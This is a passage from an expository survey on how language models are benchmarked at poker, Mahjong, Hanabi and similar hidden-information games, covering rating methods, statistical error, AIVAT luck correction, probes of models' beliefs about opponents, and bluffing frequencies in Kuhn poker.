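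This matters more in some rankings than in others. In *SocialGym* (2026), a test suite of multi-agent games, recalculating each model's rating against only the strongest, middle or weakest opponents moved it by just 8 points on average. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo often predicts real results better than more complex methods even when its assumptions fail, especially when each player has few games. But Plomecka and colleagues found a larger effect when they simulated adding each of their 39 models to the overall ranking as a newcomer. The top three ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, because the simulation gave them a larger share of games against close rivals. The overall rating combines ten games, and a model's strength can differ a lot between them, so it is more sensitive to the choice of opponents than a rating for one game would be.

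Playing every pair is also expensive. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 45 pairs for 10 models and 1,225 for 50. At 40 games a pair, the total rises from 1,800 games to 49,000. Plomecka and colleagues reduce this by scheduling fewer games for a pair once they are more than 95% confident which model is stronger. In poker, this cut the number of 100-hand matches from 75,600 to 29,932, which still cost about $1.04 million. In their simulations, a fivefold increase in models, from 10 to 50, multiplied the number of games by 17 under this method, compared with 27 under the full schedule.

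### BotzoneBench's ladder of bots

In BotzoneBench, Li and colleagues have each model play a fixed ladder of conventional game programs, so that its score does not depend on which other models take part and adding a model requires games only for that model.

The bots come from Botzone, an online platform where users have submitted about 213,000 bots. Level 0 plays at random. For each higher level, Li and colleagues used Botzone's ratings to find bots that typically won 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. They chose up to four bots per level and preferred a mix of methods, such as hand-written rules, search and machine learning. Fight the Landlord (Dou Dizhu) and Mahjong each have four levels above random play, with four bots per level. Hold'em has three levels and only four bots in all, because Botzone had few strong Hold'em bots.

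The same level corresponds to different rankings in different games. The Level 2 bots outrank 15% of Botzone's ranked bots in Fight the Landlord, 41% in Mahjong and 63% in Hold'em. The published ranks imply that Hold'em has only about 20 ranked bots in total.

A model starts at Level 0 and moves up if it wins at least 50% of its games at that level, not counting draws. Its final score consists of the level at which it stopped and its progress there, defined as twice its win rate. For example, a model that wins 34% of its games at Level 1 has a progress of 68%. In the hidden-information games, a fixed set of 32 random seeds determines the deals, and the model plays 64 games, 32 from each side. A "game" of Hold'em is a match of 20 hands, and the player with more chips at the end wins.

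The table shows results for the five largest models, all from 2025. Each entry lists the level at which the model stopped, its wins and losses there, and the published percentage.

| Model | Texas Hold'em | Fight the Landlord | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Passed every level | Level 4: 16–47, 50.8% | Level 3: 25–31, 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Level 2: 23–41, 71.9% | Level 2: 24–38, 77.4% | Level 2: 10–31, 39.2% |
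| DeepSeek-3.2 | Level 2: 30–34, 93.8% | Level 1: 27–37, 84.4% | Level 2: 14–30, 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Level 1: 30–32, 96.8% | Level 2: 20–42, 64.5% | Level 2: 9–34, 41.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Level 1: 31–33, 96.9% | Level 2: 23–40, 73.0% | Level 1: 14–22, 77.8% |

In the caption of their results table, Li and colleagues call these percentages win rates, but the numbers fit their definition of progress instead. DeepSeek won 30 of its 64 Hold'em matches at Level 2, or 46.9%, and the table gives twice that, 93.8%. If it had won 93.8% of them, it would have moved up to Level 3. Of the 14 percentages in the table above, 13 equal twice the win rate. The exception is Claude's in Mahjong, where 10 wins and 31 losses should give 48.8%. The caption also mentions 100 matches per pairing, while the text gives 64. The detailed results list 64 for all three games at every level above random play, and 16 or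 32 against the random player, so the caption is wrong here too.

Passing every level in Hold'em shows only that a model can beat the best bot available on Botzone, not that it has mastered the game. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 30 big blinds per 100 hands to Provost and colleagues' solver.

### How far luck can move a score

Suppose that a player's results in single games vary around a long-run average with a standard deviation of σ. If the games are independent, their variances add up, so the total of *n* games has a variance of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of σ√*n*. Dividing the total by *n* gives the average, whose standard deviation is

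standard error = σ ÷ √*n*

The measured average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true average about 95% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

For a win rate, each game counts as 1 or 0, and σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true chance of winning. At *p* = 50%, σ is 0.5, so over 64 games the standard error is 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25 percentage points. A model exactly as strong as its opponents would usually score anywhere from 38% to 62%. (Exchanging seats on the same deals cancels some of the luck, so the real error in BotzoneBench is probably a little smaller.)

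BotzoneBench's progress figure doubles the win rate, which also doubles the standard error, to about 12.5 points. In Hold'em, DeepSeek's progress at Level 2 is 22 points higher than Claude's. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 17 points (the square root of the sum of their squared errors), so the gap could easily be luck.

The promotion rule can turn a small difference into a large one. Gemini passed the three Hold'em levels with records of 32–28, 32–32 and 32–30. If it had lost one of the games it won at Level 2, it would have stayed there with 96.9%, just ahead of DeepSeek. A model exactly as strong as the bots at a given level has about a 55% chance of passing that level.

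In Fight the Landlord, Gemini's win rate fell from 88% at Level 1 to 69%, 50% and 25% at the next three levels, which is more like what should happen if each level is harder than the last. In Hold'em, it stayed at 50% to 53% throughout, even though each level's bots are supposed to beat those below them at least 70% of the time. The short matches are a likely reason. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand between two computer players in heads-up no-limit hold'em. If hands on Botzone vary as much, the result of a 20-hand match has a standard deviation of 13 × √20, or about 58 big blinds. A player with a huge advantage of 30 big blinds per 100 hands would then gain an average of only 6 big blinds per match and win about 54% of matches. DeepSeek won only 8 of its 16 matches against the random player, which was just enough to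 move up.

Mahjong studies often report the average placement, from 1 for first to 4 for last. If all four places are equally likely, the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the standard error over 100 games is 0.11. In 100 games, one of the small models that Xu trained came first 10 times, second 16 times, third 35 times and last 39 times. That gives an average of 3.03, a standard deviation of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.10. Wang and colleagues' original Mahjong test used 50 games per model, so the standard error would be about 0.16.

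If two averages each have an error of 0.10, the difference between them has an error of 0.14. Xu first compared the model above with a second one, trained to copy Mortal's choices, using different deals for each. The second model averaged 3.20, and Xu initially took the gap of 0.17 as a sign that the second model was weaker. When it played the same deals as the first, it averaged 3.01.

Even when the two models played the same deals from the same seats, the difference between them had a standard error of 0.12 places, so a measured difference must exceed about 0.24 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Xu estimates that 100 paired games would detect a true difference of 0.25 places only half the time, and a difference of 0.34 places 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 places 80% of the time would take more than 1,100 paired games. For comparison, random play and play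 equal to Mortal's differ by 1.4 places.

### Duplicate deals

In a duplicate match, the players play each deal twice and swap seats in between. Suppose model A receives two aces against model B's two kings and wins 30 big blinds. In the replay, B has the aces and wins only 18. Over the two hands, A is ahead by 12, and the value of the aces has mostly cancelled out. If A's advantage in skill is worth *s* a hand and the better cards are worth *c*, A scores *s* + *c* and then *s* − *c*, for an average of *s*. This works well with language models because the harness can start the replay without any record of the first game, whereas a human would remember the cards.

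Plomecka and colleagues use duplicate deals in Game Arena's poker matches. With four players, it takes four games for the model to play a deal once from each seat, so Xu's 100 Mahjong games consisted of 25 deals.

Fixed seeds do not eliminate luck as a confounding variable, although Li and colleagues write that theirs do. A player who mixes strategies may bluff in one game but not in the replay. If one model folds early and another stays in with the same cards, the later community cards affect only the second model's result. In Mahjong, a player who claims a discard changes who draws which tile from then on. This probably helps explain why using the same deals reduced Xu's error only from 0.14 to 0.12. A fixed set of deals is also a sample, and a model may happen to play those 32 deals better than it would play most others.

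### Removing luck with AIVAT

In poker, luck can hide even a large difference in skill. Burch and colleagues give the example of Claudico, a program that lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 80,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the standard error is 1,300 ÷ √80,000, or 4.6 bb/100. The professionals' win was only about two standard errors from zero after seven days of play.

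AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) estimates how lucky a player was in each hand and subtracts that from the result. It works best when the researchers know at least one player's exact strategy. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, that player is the solver.

The language model cannot see the solver's cards, so it would have made the same choices whatever they were. AIVAT therefore calculates what the model would have won or lost, with the same betting, against every hand the solver could have held. It averages these results, weighting each by the chance that the solver would hold that hand and bet that way. Suppose the model wins 10 big blinds, but when the solver bets this way, it has a losing hand 60% of the time and a winning hand 40% of the time. The result becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 big blinds.

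To correct for luck in the model's cards and the community cards, AIVAT uses a value function, prepared in advance, that estimates how much a position is worth. After each deal, AIVAT compares the position's value with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the model's result. If a card makes the position worth 4 big blinds when the average was 1, AIVAT subtracts 3.

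**The solver's random choices.** Suppose the model bluffs, and the solver responds by folding 60% of the time and calling 40%. The position is worth 3 big blinds to the model after a fold and −5 after a call, which averages −0.2. If the solver folds, the model was lucky by 3.2 big blinds, and AIVAT subtracts that from its score. If the solver calls, the model was unlucky by 4.8, and AIVAT adds that back.

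The corrections do not favour either player, because they average zero. In the bluffing example, 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.4 × 4.8 = 0. This holds even if the value function is wrong. If it had valued the fold at 10 and the call at 0, the average would have been 6 and the corrections 4 and −6, which also average zero (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0). A poor value function removes less luck, but it does not shift the long-run average. Burch and colleagues prove this in general. For the other part of the method, they rely on an earlier result showing that averaging over the solver's possible cards leaves the expected result unchanged. A player therefore cannot gain by adopting a style that suits the method.

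Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program. The last column below follows from the standard error formula, in which the number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

| Luck removed | Standard deviation (big blinds per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 100% |
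| Cards dealt | 10.6 | 67% |
| Cards dealt, with an average over one player's possible hands | 8.0 | 38% |
| Full AIVAT, including that player's choices | 4.0 | 10% |

The number of hands needed for a given precision scales with the square of the standard deviation, so the 3.2-fold cut here reduces it to about a tenth. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. For that win rate to be two standard errors above zero, a player would need about 270,000 ordinary hands, or 26,000 with AIVAT.

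Correcting for luck can turn a win into a loss. Over 5,000 hands against the solver, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting won 29.1 bb/100 in actual chips. Averaging over the solver's possible cards reduced this to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracted 9.6 for cards and 13.8 for solver choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4, leaving a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

That estimate still has a standard error of 3.7. GPT-5.3, the top-ranked model, lost 16.0 with a standard error of 3.0, so the two are too close to separate. Inconsistent ± figures in Provost and colleagues' main results table make such comparisons harder. The figures are one standard error for these two models but about two for Claude Opus 4.6, which has ±8.6 in that table and a standard error of 4.4 in the detailed results.

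AIVAT's guarantee also depends on fixing the value function before looking at the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead fitted the value function to the same hands they were evaluating, 10,000 that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. With one choice of function, every player appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, they could seemingly prove that any given player was winning or that the same player was losing.

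When two language models play each other, researchers usually do not know the probabilities behind either model's choices. They can then correct only for the luck of the cards, which reduced the number of hands needed by about a third in Burch and colleagues' test. This is one reason rating models against each other in poker takes so many games. Game Arena allows up to 200 matches of 100 hands for each pair. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 20,000 hands would still be about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, before any benefit from duplicate deals.

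## Tracking what the other players hold

A model can lose chips in Leduc Hold'em because it misjudges what the opponent holds, or because it judges this correctly and then picks the wrong action. The score doesn't show which mistake the model made, so some researchers have tried to measure its beliefs about the opponent's hand directly.

### From a raise to a decision

Take the player with a queen again, but suppose the opponent now raises with 90% of kings, 20% of jacks and 40% of queens. Updating the starting probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in the same way as before gives

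chance of a king = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 69%

The jack and the queen are now at about 15% each.

The player then uses this belief to choose an action. If nobody bets again, a queen beats a king only when the public card is the last queen, which happens one time in four. It beats a jack three times in four and splits the pot with the other queen. Averaging these outcomes under the new belief gives the player an expected share of about 37% of the pot, down from 50% before the raise. In the version with equal forced bets, the player needs 33% to break even on a call, so the player should call. If this opponent raised only with kings, the expected share would be 25% and the player should fold.

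A model has to read the hand and the betting correctly, know how often its opponent raises with each card, update its belief about the opponent's card, and choose the best action given that belief. Any of these steps can fail. Provost and colleagues saw models fail at the first step by misreading their own cards. Knowing the opponent's habits is often the hardest part because the prompt rarely states them, so the model has to learn them from earlier hands or make a reasonable assumption.

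### Reading beliefs from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured beliefs and actions separately. They mainly used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, because open models let researchers record the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. The models played three kinds of game:

- **Generalized Kuhn Poker** has three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three betting rounds. Each player holds one card, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins.
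- In the **repeated matrix games**, the model and one opponent choose A or B at the same time for up to 30 rounds, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model cannot see.
- In **The Chameleon**, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

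For each position, the researchers measured the model's stated belief and its internal belief. They got the stated belief by asking the model a direct question, such as which card Player 0 was most likely to hold, and the internal belief by using a linear probe. A language model processes its prompt in layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers. The probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer, taken just before the model chooses its action. The researchers fit the weights on games whose hidden facts they knew, without changing the model, then tested the probe on new games. Of the 2,000 poker hands, they used 1,300 to fit the weights, 300 to choose the settings and 400 for the test.

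They compared the internal and stated beliefs on five hidden quantities: the matrix-game opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, an opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in The Chameleon. The internal belief was more accurate for every quantity except the secret word. Some stated beliefs were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

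Both kinds of belief got worse when the inference took more steps. In one set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the prompt stated how often each type played A, the larger models scored above 75%. When each type had one set of probabilities for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each new action. In the Leduc example, a king and a jack are equally likely before the raise. A raise is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely with a king, so the odds of a king against a jack should become 4.5 to 1. In general,

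correct change in log odds = log(chance of the action with one card ÷ chance of the action with the other)

The researchers calculated the correlation between the correct changes and the actual ones across many games. For internal beliefs, it fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, Llama's early changes were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. A change half as large as it should be on this scale would move the odds after the raise in Leduc to only 2.1 to 1. Stated beliefs started out less consistent with the correct changes and became even less so.

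The poker result is harder to interpret than the matrix-game result. The correct update depends on how the opponent plays each card, which the researchers took from the opponent model's own action probabilities. The player never sees these probabilities, so a low correlation may mean that it does not know the opponent's habits. The decline in the matrix games is better evidence of a failure to update, because the prompt includes both types' probabilities. However, small errors in the probe affect the measure more as a game goes on, because one type is close to certain after many rounds, and a move from 98% to 99% doubles the odds.

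### Could the probe be doing the inference?

The model's internal state might contain only a record of past actions, with the probe working out the answer from it. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the matrix games: past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the description of the two types. This predictor identified the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe on Llama's internal state did, as expected, since counting how often the opponent has played A nearly gives the answer. It did no better than chance on the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better. A linear formula cannot get these two answers from the raw information, so the model had probably done some of the computation itself.

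This control covers only the matrix games. In poker, players tend to bet more with high cards, and a linear predictor could learn this pattern from the bet sizes alone. Without the same control for poker, it is unclear how much of the inference the model did.

The probe also has an advantage that the control does not remove. It is trained on 1,300 hands labeled with the opponents' true cards, so it can learn how these particular opponents bet. The model has no such examples when it states a belief. Part of the gap between internal and stated beliefs in poker may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from knowledge the model fails to express.

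The secret word in The Chameleon fits this explanation. It is the only one of the five quantities for which the model's stated belief was more accurate than the estimate from its internal state, and the only one for which the researchers did not train a probe. Instead, they measured how closely the internal state matched the model's representation of each candidate word. They attribute the reversal to this cruder method, but we would also expect it if the other probes owed some of their lead to training on true answers.

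*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes probes that read the rank of a hand and its chance of winning from a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A two-layer probe was more accurate overall than a linear one, but it can also do more of the calculation itself, so its higher accuracy does not settle how much the model had worked out. Sobotka and colleagues tried a more complex probe on the opponent's type, and its accuracy fell in the same way as the inference took more steps. That makes it less likely that the models had the right answer in a form the linear probe could not read.

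### Acting on a belief

In a matrix game against a fixed opponent, it is easy to calculate the best reply to a belief about how the opponent plays. Suppose move A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while move B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the model believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise, it should play A, because it can expect an average of 4.8 points from A and 3.6 from B.

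Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to the beliefs their probes had decoded in 1,000 matrix games. In about 95% of the games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, replying this way would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, while its own play achieved only 34.4%.

The 34.4% is a better measure of the problem than the 95%. A model's "own play" means the probabilities it gives to A and B, and it almost always gives some probability to both. The best reply therefore scores higher whenever it picks the better action, even if only by a hundredth of a point, so the 95% mostly shows how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only the model's most likely action. They made this comparison only for the matrix games. In poker, the best reply also depends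 on what the other players will do later in the hand.

One cause of Llama's poor play was a preference for the label A, which had nothing to do with strategy. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when the decoded belief favoured A, but the probability it gave B when the belief favoured B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred the letter A after the researchers swapped the order of the options, so the preference was for the label and not the position.

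The researchers also tried to change the models' beliefs directly by adding the probe's weights to the internal state. In poker, this should push a model towards believing that an opponent holds a high card. If the model used this belief, its actions should have moved towards those it chose when the opponent really held a high card and bet accordingly. In the matrix games, such changes moved play in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50%. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more but did not consistently earn them more points.

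A model can also play well when the probe finds little information about the opponent's type. In the hardest version of the two-type game, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play. The probe identified the type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, both more often than in the easiest version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without first identifying the type.

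### Models that can reason before answering

The open models had to reply with only their action, so they could not write out the calculation first. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of stated beliefs with three closed models: GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before they answered.

Written reasoning helped GPT-5 and Claude state more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly removed their preference for one letter. Both models did better with separate red and blue rounds, probably because the extra probabilities gave them more ways to tell the two types apart. Their belief updates still got worse over a long game, but more slowly than the other models' did.

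GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing, still preferred one letter, in its case B. The best reply to its stated belief would have earned more than its own play only 8.5% of the time in games with two actions, but 28.1% of the time in games with three. The researchers report this comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it does not show how well the two reasoning models act on their beliefs.

### Suspicion-Agent

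*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to produce all of these steps by prompting. GPT-4 received the rules of Leduc but no training on the game. It first turned the game state into ordinary text, then reviewed the earlier games and described the opponent's habits. Next, it gave a probability for each card the opponent might hold, predicted how the opponent would respond to each action, estimated its chances of winning and chose a move.

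This is first-order reasoning about the opponent. A second-order version added a question about what the opponent probably believed about GPT-4's habits. A player needs second-order reasoning to plan a bluff, because a raise with a jack works only if the opponent takes it as a sign of a better card.

Over 100 games against each opponent, the second-order version won 142 chips from NFSP, about 45 from DQN and 24 from DMC (deep Monte Carlo, another method that learns by playing against itself). It lost 22 to CFR+. If the result of one game has a standard deviation of even 3 chips, the total for 100 games has a standard deviation of 30, so the win over DMC and the loss to CFR+ could both be luck.

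The extra prompts probably helped. Without modelling its opponent, GPT-4 lost 72 chips to DMC and 89 to CFR+. Against DMC, it lost 26 with first-order reasoning and won 24 with second-order reasoning. The swing of 96 chips from no modelling to second-order reasoning is more than twice the standard deviation of such a difference, which would be about 42 under the same assumption.

Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4 information that a Leduc player normally lacks by showing it the opponent's card after every game, including those that ended in a fold. In a 50-game test without this information, GPT-4 lost 45 chips to CFR+ instead of 16 and won 18 from DMC instead of 36, but both differences are small enough to be luck.

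The chip totals do not show whether GPT-4's card probabilities were right. Later work gives reason to doubt models' descriptions of their opponents. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models played Texas Hold'em with a memory file in which they could record other players' habits. Researchers compared 56 of these descriptions with how the opponents played. The models had the direction right in 31 of them (55.4%), which is not significantly better than chance. Models with a memory also changed their play about twice as much during a session as models without one, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

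### Scoring stated beliefs

A direct test is to ask the model for probabilities and compare them with the hidden card. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model puts the chance of a king at 69% and the opponent has one, the squared difference is about 0.10. If the opponent has another card, it is about 0.48. Lower scores are better, and over many hands, stating the true probabilities gives the lowest average. In Leduc against a program with a known strategy, a harness could also compare the model's answer with the exact correct belief, calculated as in the example at the start of this section.

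Some tests with similar names measure something else. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Hold'em at one table and scored them on nine skills. The "prediction accuracy" score combines how well a model identifies types of hand, how close its stated chances of winning are to the real ones, and how much it uses the vocabulary of ranges. A model can therefore gain points by talking about ranges even if it gets them wrong.

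Half of the "opponent reading" score in Singla and colleagues' test depends on how differently a model plays against different opponents. For the other half, three language models grade its written reasoning, with full marks if it names an opponent, a tendency and an adjustment. Because the graders are given little beyond that text, a detailed but false description can score as well as a true one. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.46 out of 1. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a stricter procedure, in which the judge receives hand ranges and winning chances from a solver and checks the model's factual claims against them. A separate score covers whether the action follows from the reasoning.

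The most direct test of stated probabilities is a chess variant designed by Joshi (2026) in *Confident at the moment of action*. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. Its Brier score across all its captures was 0.14, worse than the 0.02 it would have scored by treating every opposing piece as equally likely to be royal. Stronger models did better, but in very small samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was right in 4 of the 8 captures to which it had given at least a 50% chance.

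None of the prediction methods Joshi tried reliably beat the equal-chance guess against this opponent, so the model's mistake was overconfidence, not failing to find the piece. Flash-Lite may also be an unusually bad case, since it ranked last of 15 models at judging its own certainty on another benchmark. In one game, it assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and 0% to a third square. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and this turned out to be the royal piece. The model won, so a test that counted only wins would have recorded a success despite the wrong prediction.

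In the deduction game Clue, players try to work out which suspect, weapon and room cards are hidden in an envelope. There are six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms, so 324 combinations are possible. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a text version for six model players, in which play continues after the first correct accusation so that every model has a chance to reach an answer. A random guess is very unlikely to be right, so a correct accusation is good evidence of correct deduction, but it does not show how accurate the model's beliefs were earlier in the game.

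Hanabi requires players to track beliefs to cooperate. They see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about them. The team scores up to 25 points by playing its cards in the right order. Each player has to work out what their own cards might be and what the other players know about the cards they hold. In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a model that gives a hint must write down how it expects the other player to interpret the hint, which is a second-order belief.

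The harness can do much of this tracking. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), the prompt lists every identity each hidden card could still have. Suppose a player holds a yellow two and a red five and receives a hint about red. The hint identifies the five as red and implies that the other card is not, so the list excludes red identities for that other card.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi and then had four of the best track these deductions in their own notes. Their average scores fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. The paper cites scores of about 18 to 23 points for experienced human players, while the best models averaged 15 to 18 even when given lists of the deductions. The drop in scores is only indirect evidence about belief tracking, because the prompts also differed in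 other ways.

Having the right list did not always help. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the list from the *SPIN-Bench* prompt, Grok-3-mini's average rose from 14.5 to 15.4 over ten games with the same deal. Their own prompt, which included the list and told the model to calculate probabilities from it, raised the average to 16.1. With so few games, these differences could be luck. The results were clearer in the full test, where most models trained to reason at length before answering did better with the prompt containing the list, strategy advice and instructions to calculate than with a minimal prompt. All but one of the other models did worse.

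## Bluffing in Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em

A bluff is a bet or raise with a hand that will probably lose if the other player calls. Solvers bluff because predictable betting wins less, so bluffing has a strategic basis apart from the psychology people often associate with it. In a small enough game, researchers can use simple algebra to calculate the correct amount of bluffing and compare it with how often a language model bluffs.

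### The bluffing ratio in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second player may check or bet one chip. A player facing a bet either folds or adds one chip to call, and nobody can raise. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

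A player facing a bet should always call with the king and always fold the jack. The queen is the hard case because it beats a jack and loses to a king. The pot holds two opening chips and the chip just bet, so a call risks one chip to win three. If a share *b* of the opponent's bets are bluffs with the jack,

average gain from calling = 3*b* − (1 − *b*) = 4*b* − 1

This is zero when *b* is one quarter. If the opponent bluffs less often, a player holding the queen should always fold, and if the opponent bluffs more often, the player should always call. To make calling and folding equally good, the opponent must therefore bet with the jack once for every three bets with the king.

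The same method gives the caller's frequency. A first player with a jack loses one chip by checking. Betting loses two chips if the opponent calls and wins one if the opponent folds. The opponent holds the king half the time and always calls with it. If an opponent holding the queen calls with probability *c*, the bluff averages −1 + (1 − 3*c*) ÷ 2, which equals the −1 from checking when *c* is one third.

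The full equilibrium has one free number, α, which the first player can set anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens | Bet with probability α | Check | Bet with probability 3α |
| First player checked and faces a bet | Fold | Call with probability α + 1/3 | Call |
| Second player after a check | Bet with probability 1/3 | Check | Bet |
| Second player facing a bet | Fold | Call with probability 1/3 | Call |

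The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, whatever the value of α. The simplest case to check is α = 0, when the first player never opens with a bet. The first player's average results in the six equally likely deals are then −1 (jack against queen), −1 (jack against king), +2/3 (queen against jack), −4/3 (queen against king), +4/3 (king against jack) and +1 (king against queen). These add up to −1/3, so the average over the six deals is −1/18.

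If the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the table, the first player can respond by always folding a queen to a bet and always opening with a bet when holding a king. The second player's average gain of 1/18 then becomes a loss of 1/18.

Bluffing is also part of equilibrium play in larger games. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a three-player version of Kuhn poker in which players sometimes bluff with weak cards and sometimes check strong ones to invite a bet. For Leduc, *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives a computed equilibrium in which the first player opens with a bet 7% of the time with a jack and 75% of the time with a king. After a check, the second player bets 30% of the time with a jack and always with a king. The bets with a jack are only partly bluffs, because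 the public card will pair the jack about one time in five.

### Why one bluff proves nothing

In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds a jack after the first player checks should bet a third of the time. Either betting or checking is therefore correct in any single hand, and only the frequency of betting over many identical positions can be wrong. In ordinary play, this position comes up in at most one hand in six, or about 17 times in 100 hands. With so few cases, a perfect player's measured betting rate could easily fall anywhere from 11% to 56%. A test harness can give the model the same position 1,000 times, which narrows the range to about 30% to 36%.

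The first player's bluffing is harder to judge because α can be zero. A model that never bluffs as first player may be playing perfectly, as long as it also never makes an opening bet with a king. The test for the first player is the ratio of jack bets to king bets.

### Whether models can randomise

Language models have a source of randomness because they write by sampling one token at a time from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. To bluff one time in three, a model would have to give "bet" a probability of one third when it answers.

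Language models rarely randomize their choices at a given probability. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. All eight switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as the stated probability passed 50%. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice in 100 requests, and raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

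More recent models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested how six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose between two options at nine stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely option every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. One of the probabilities was one third, the correct bluffing rate for the second player's jack, so these models would probably never bluff even if told the correct rate.

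The loss from this habit is easy to calculate in Kuhn poker. A second player who knows the equilibrium perfectly but always takes the more likely action never bluffs with the jack and never calls with the queen. The first player's best reply is to bet every jack, which wins the pot whenever the second player has the queen, and to fold every queen to a bet. The second player then loses 1/6 of a chip per hand. But the same player still wins the full 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent, so a match against a solver would not reveal the weakness.

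Showing models their earlier choices did not solve the problem. When Foster asked for ten choices in a row, with one option to be picked with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 picked that option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent random choices would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. An opponent who had counted three bluffs could safely fold to the next bet.

Foster also tested whether models choose the right probabilities for themselves, using a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. Raising the first player's prize for matching on one option should leave that player's own mix at 50–50, since the mix only has to keep the opponent from gaining. Likewise, the bluffing ratio in Kuhn poker depends on the odds the caller faces. When the prize was eight times the base amount and the models could reason first,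 they chose the option with the large prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for human players in an earlier experiment. In all 28 sampled replies that Foster read from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action.

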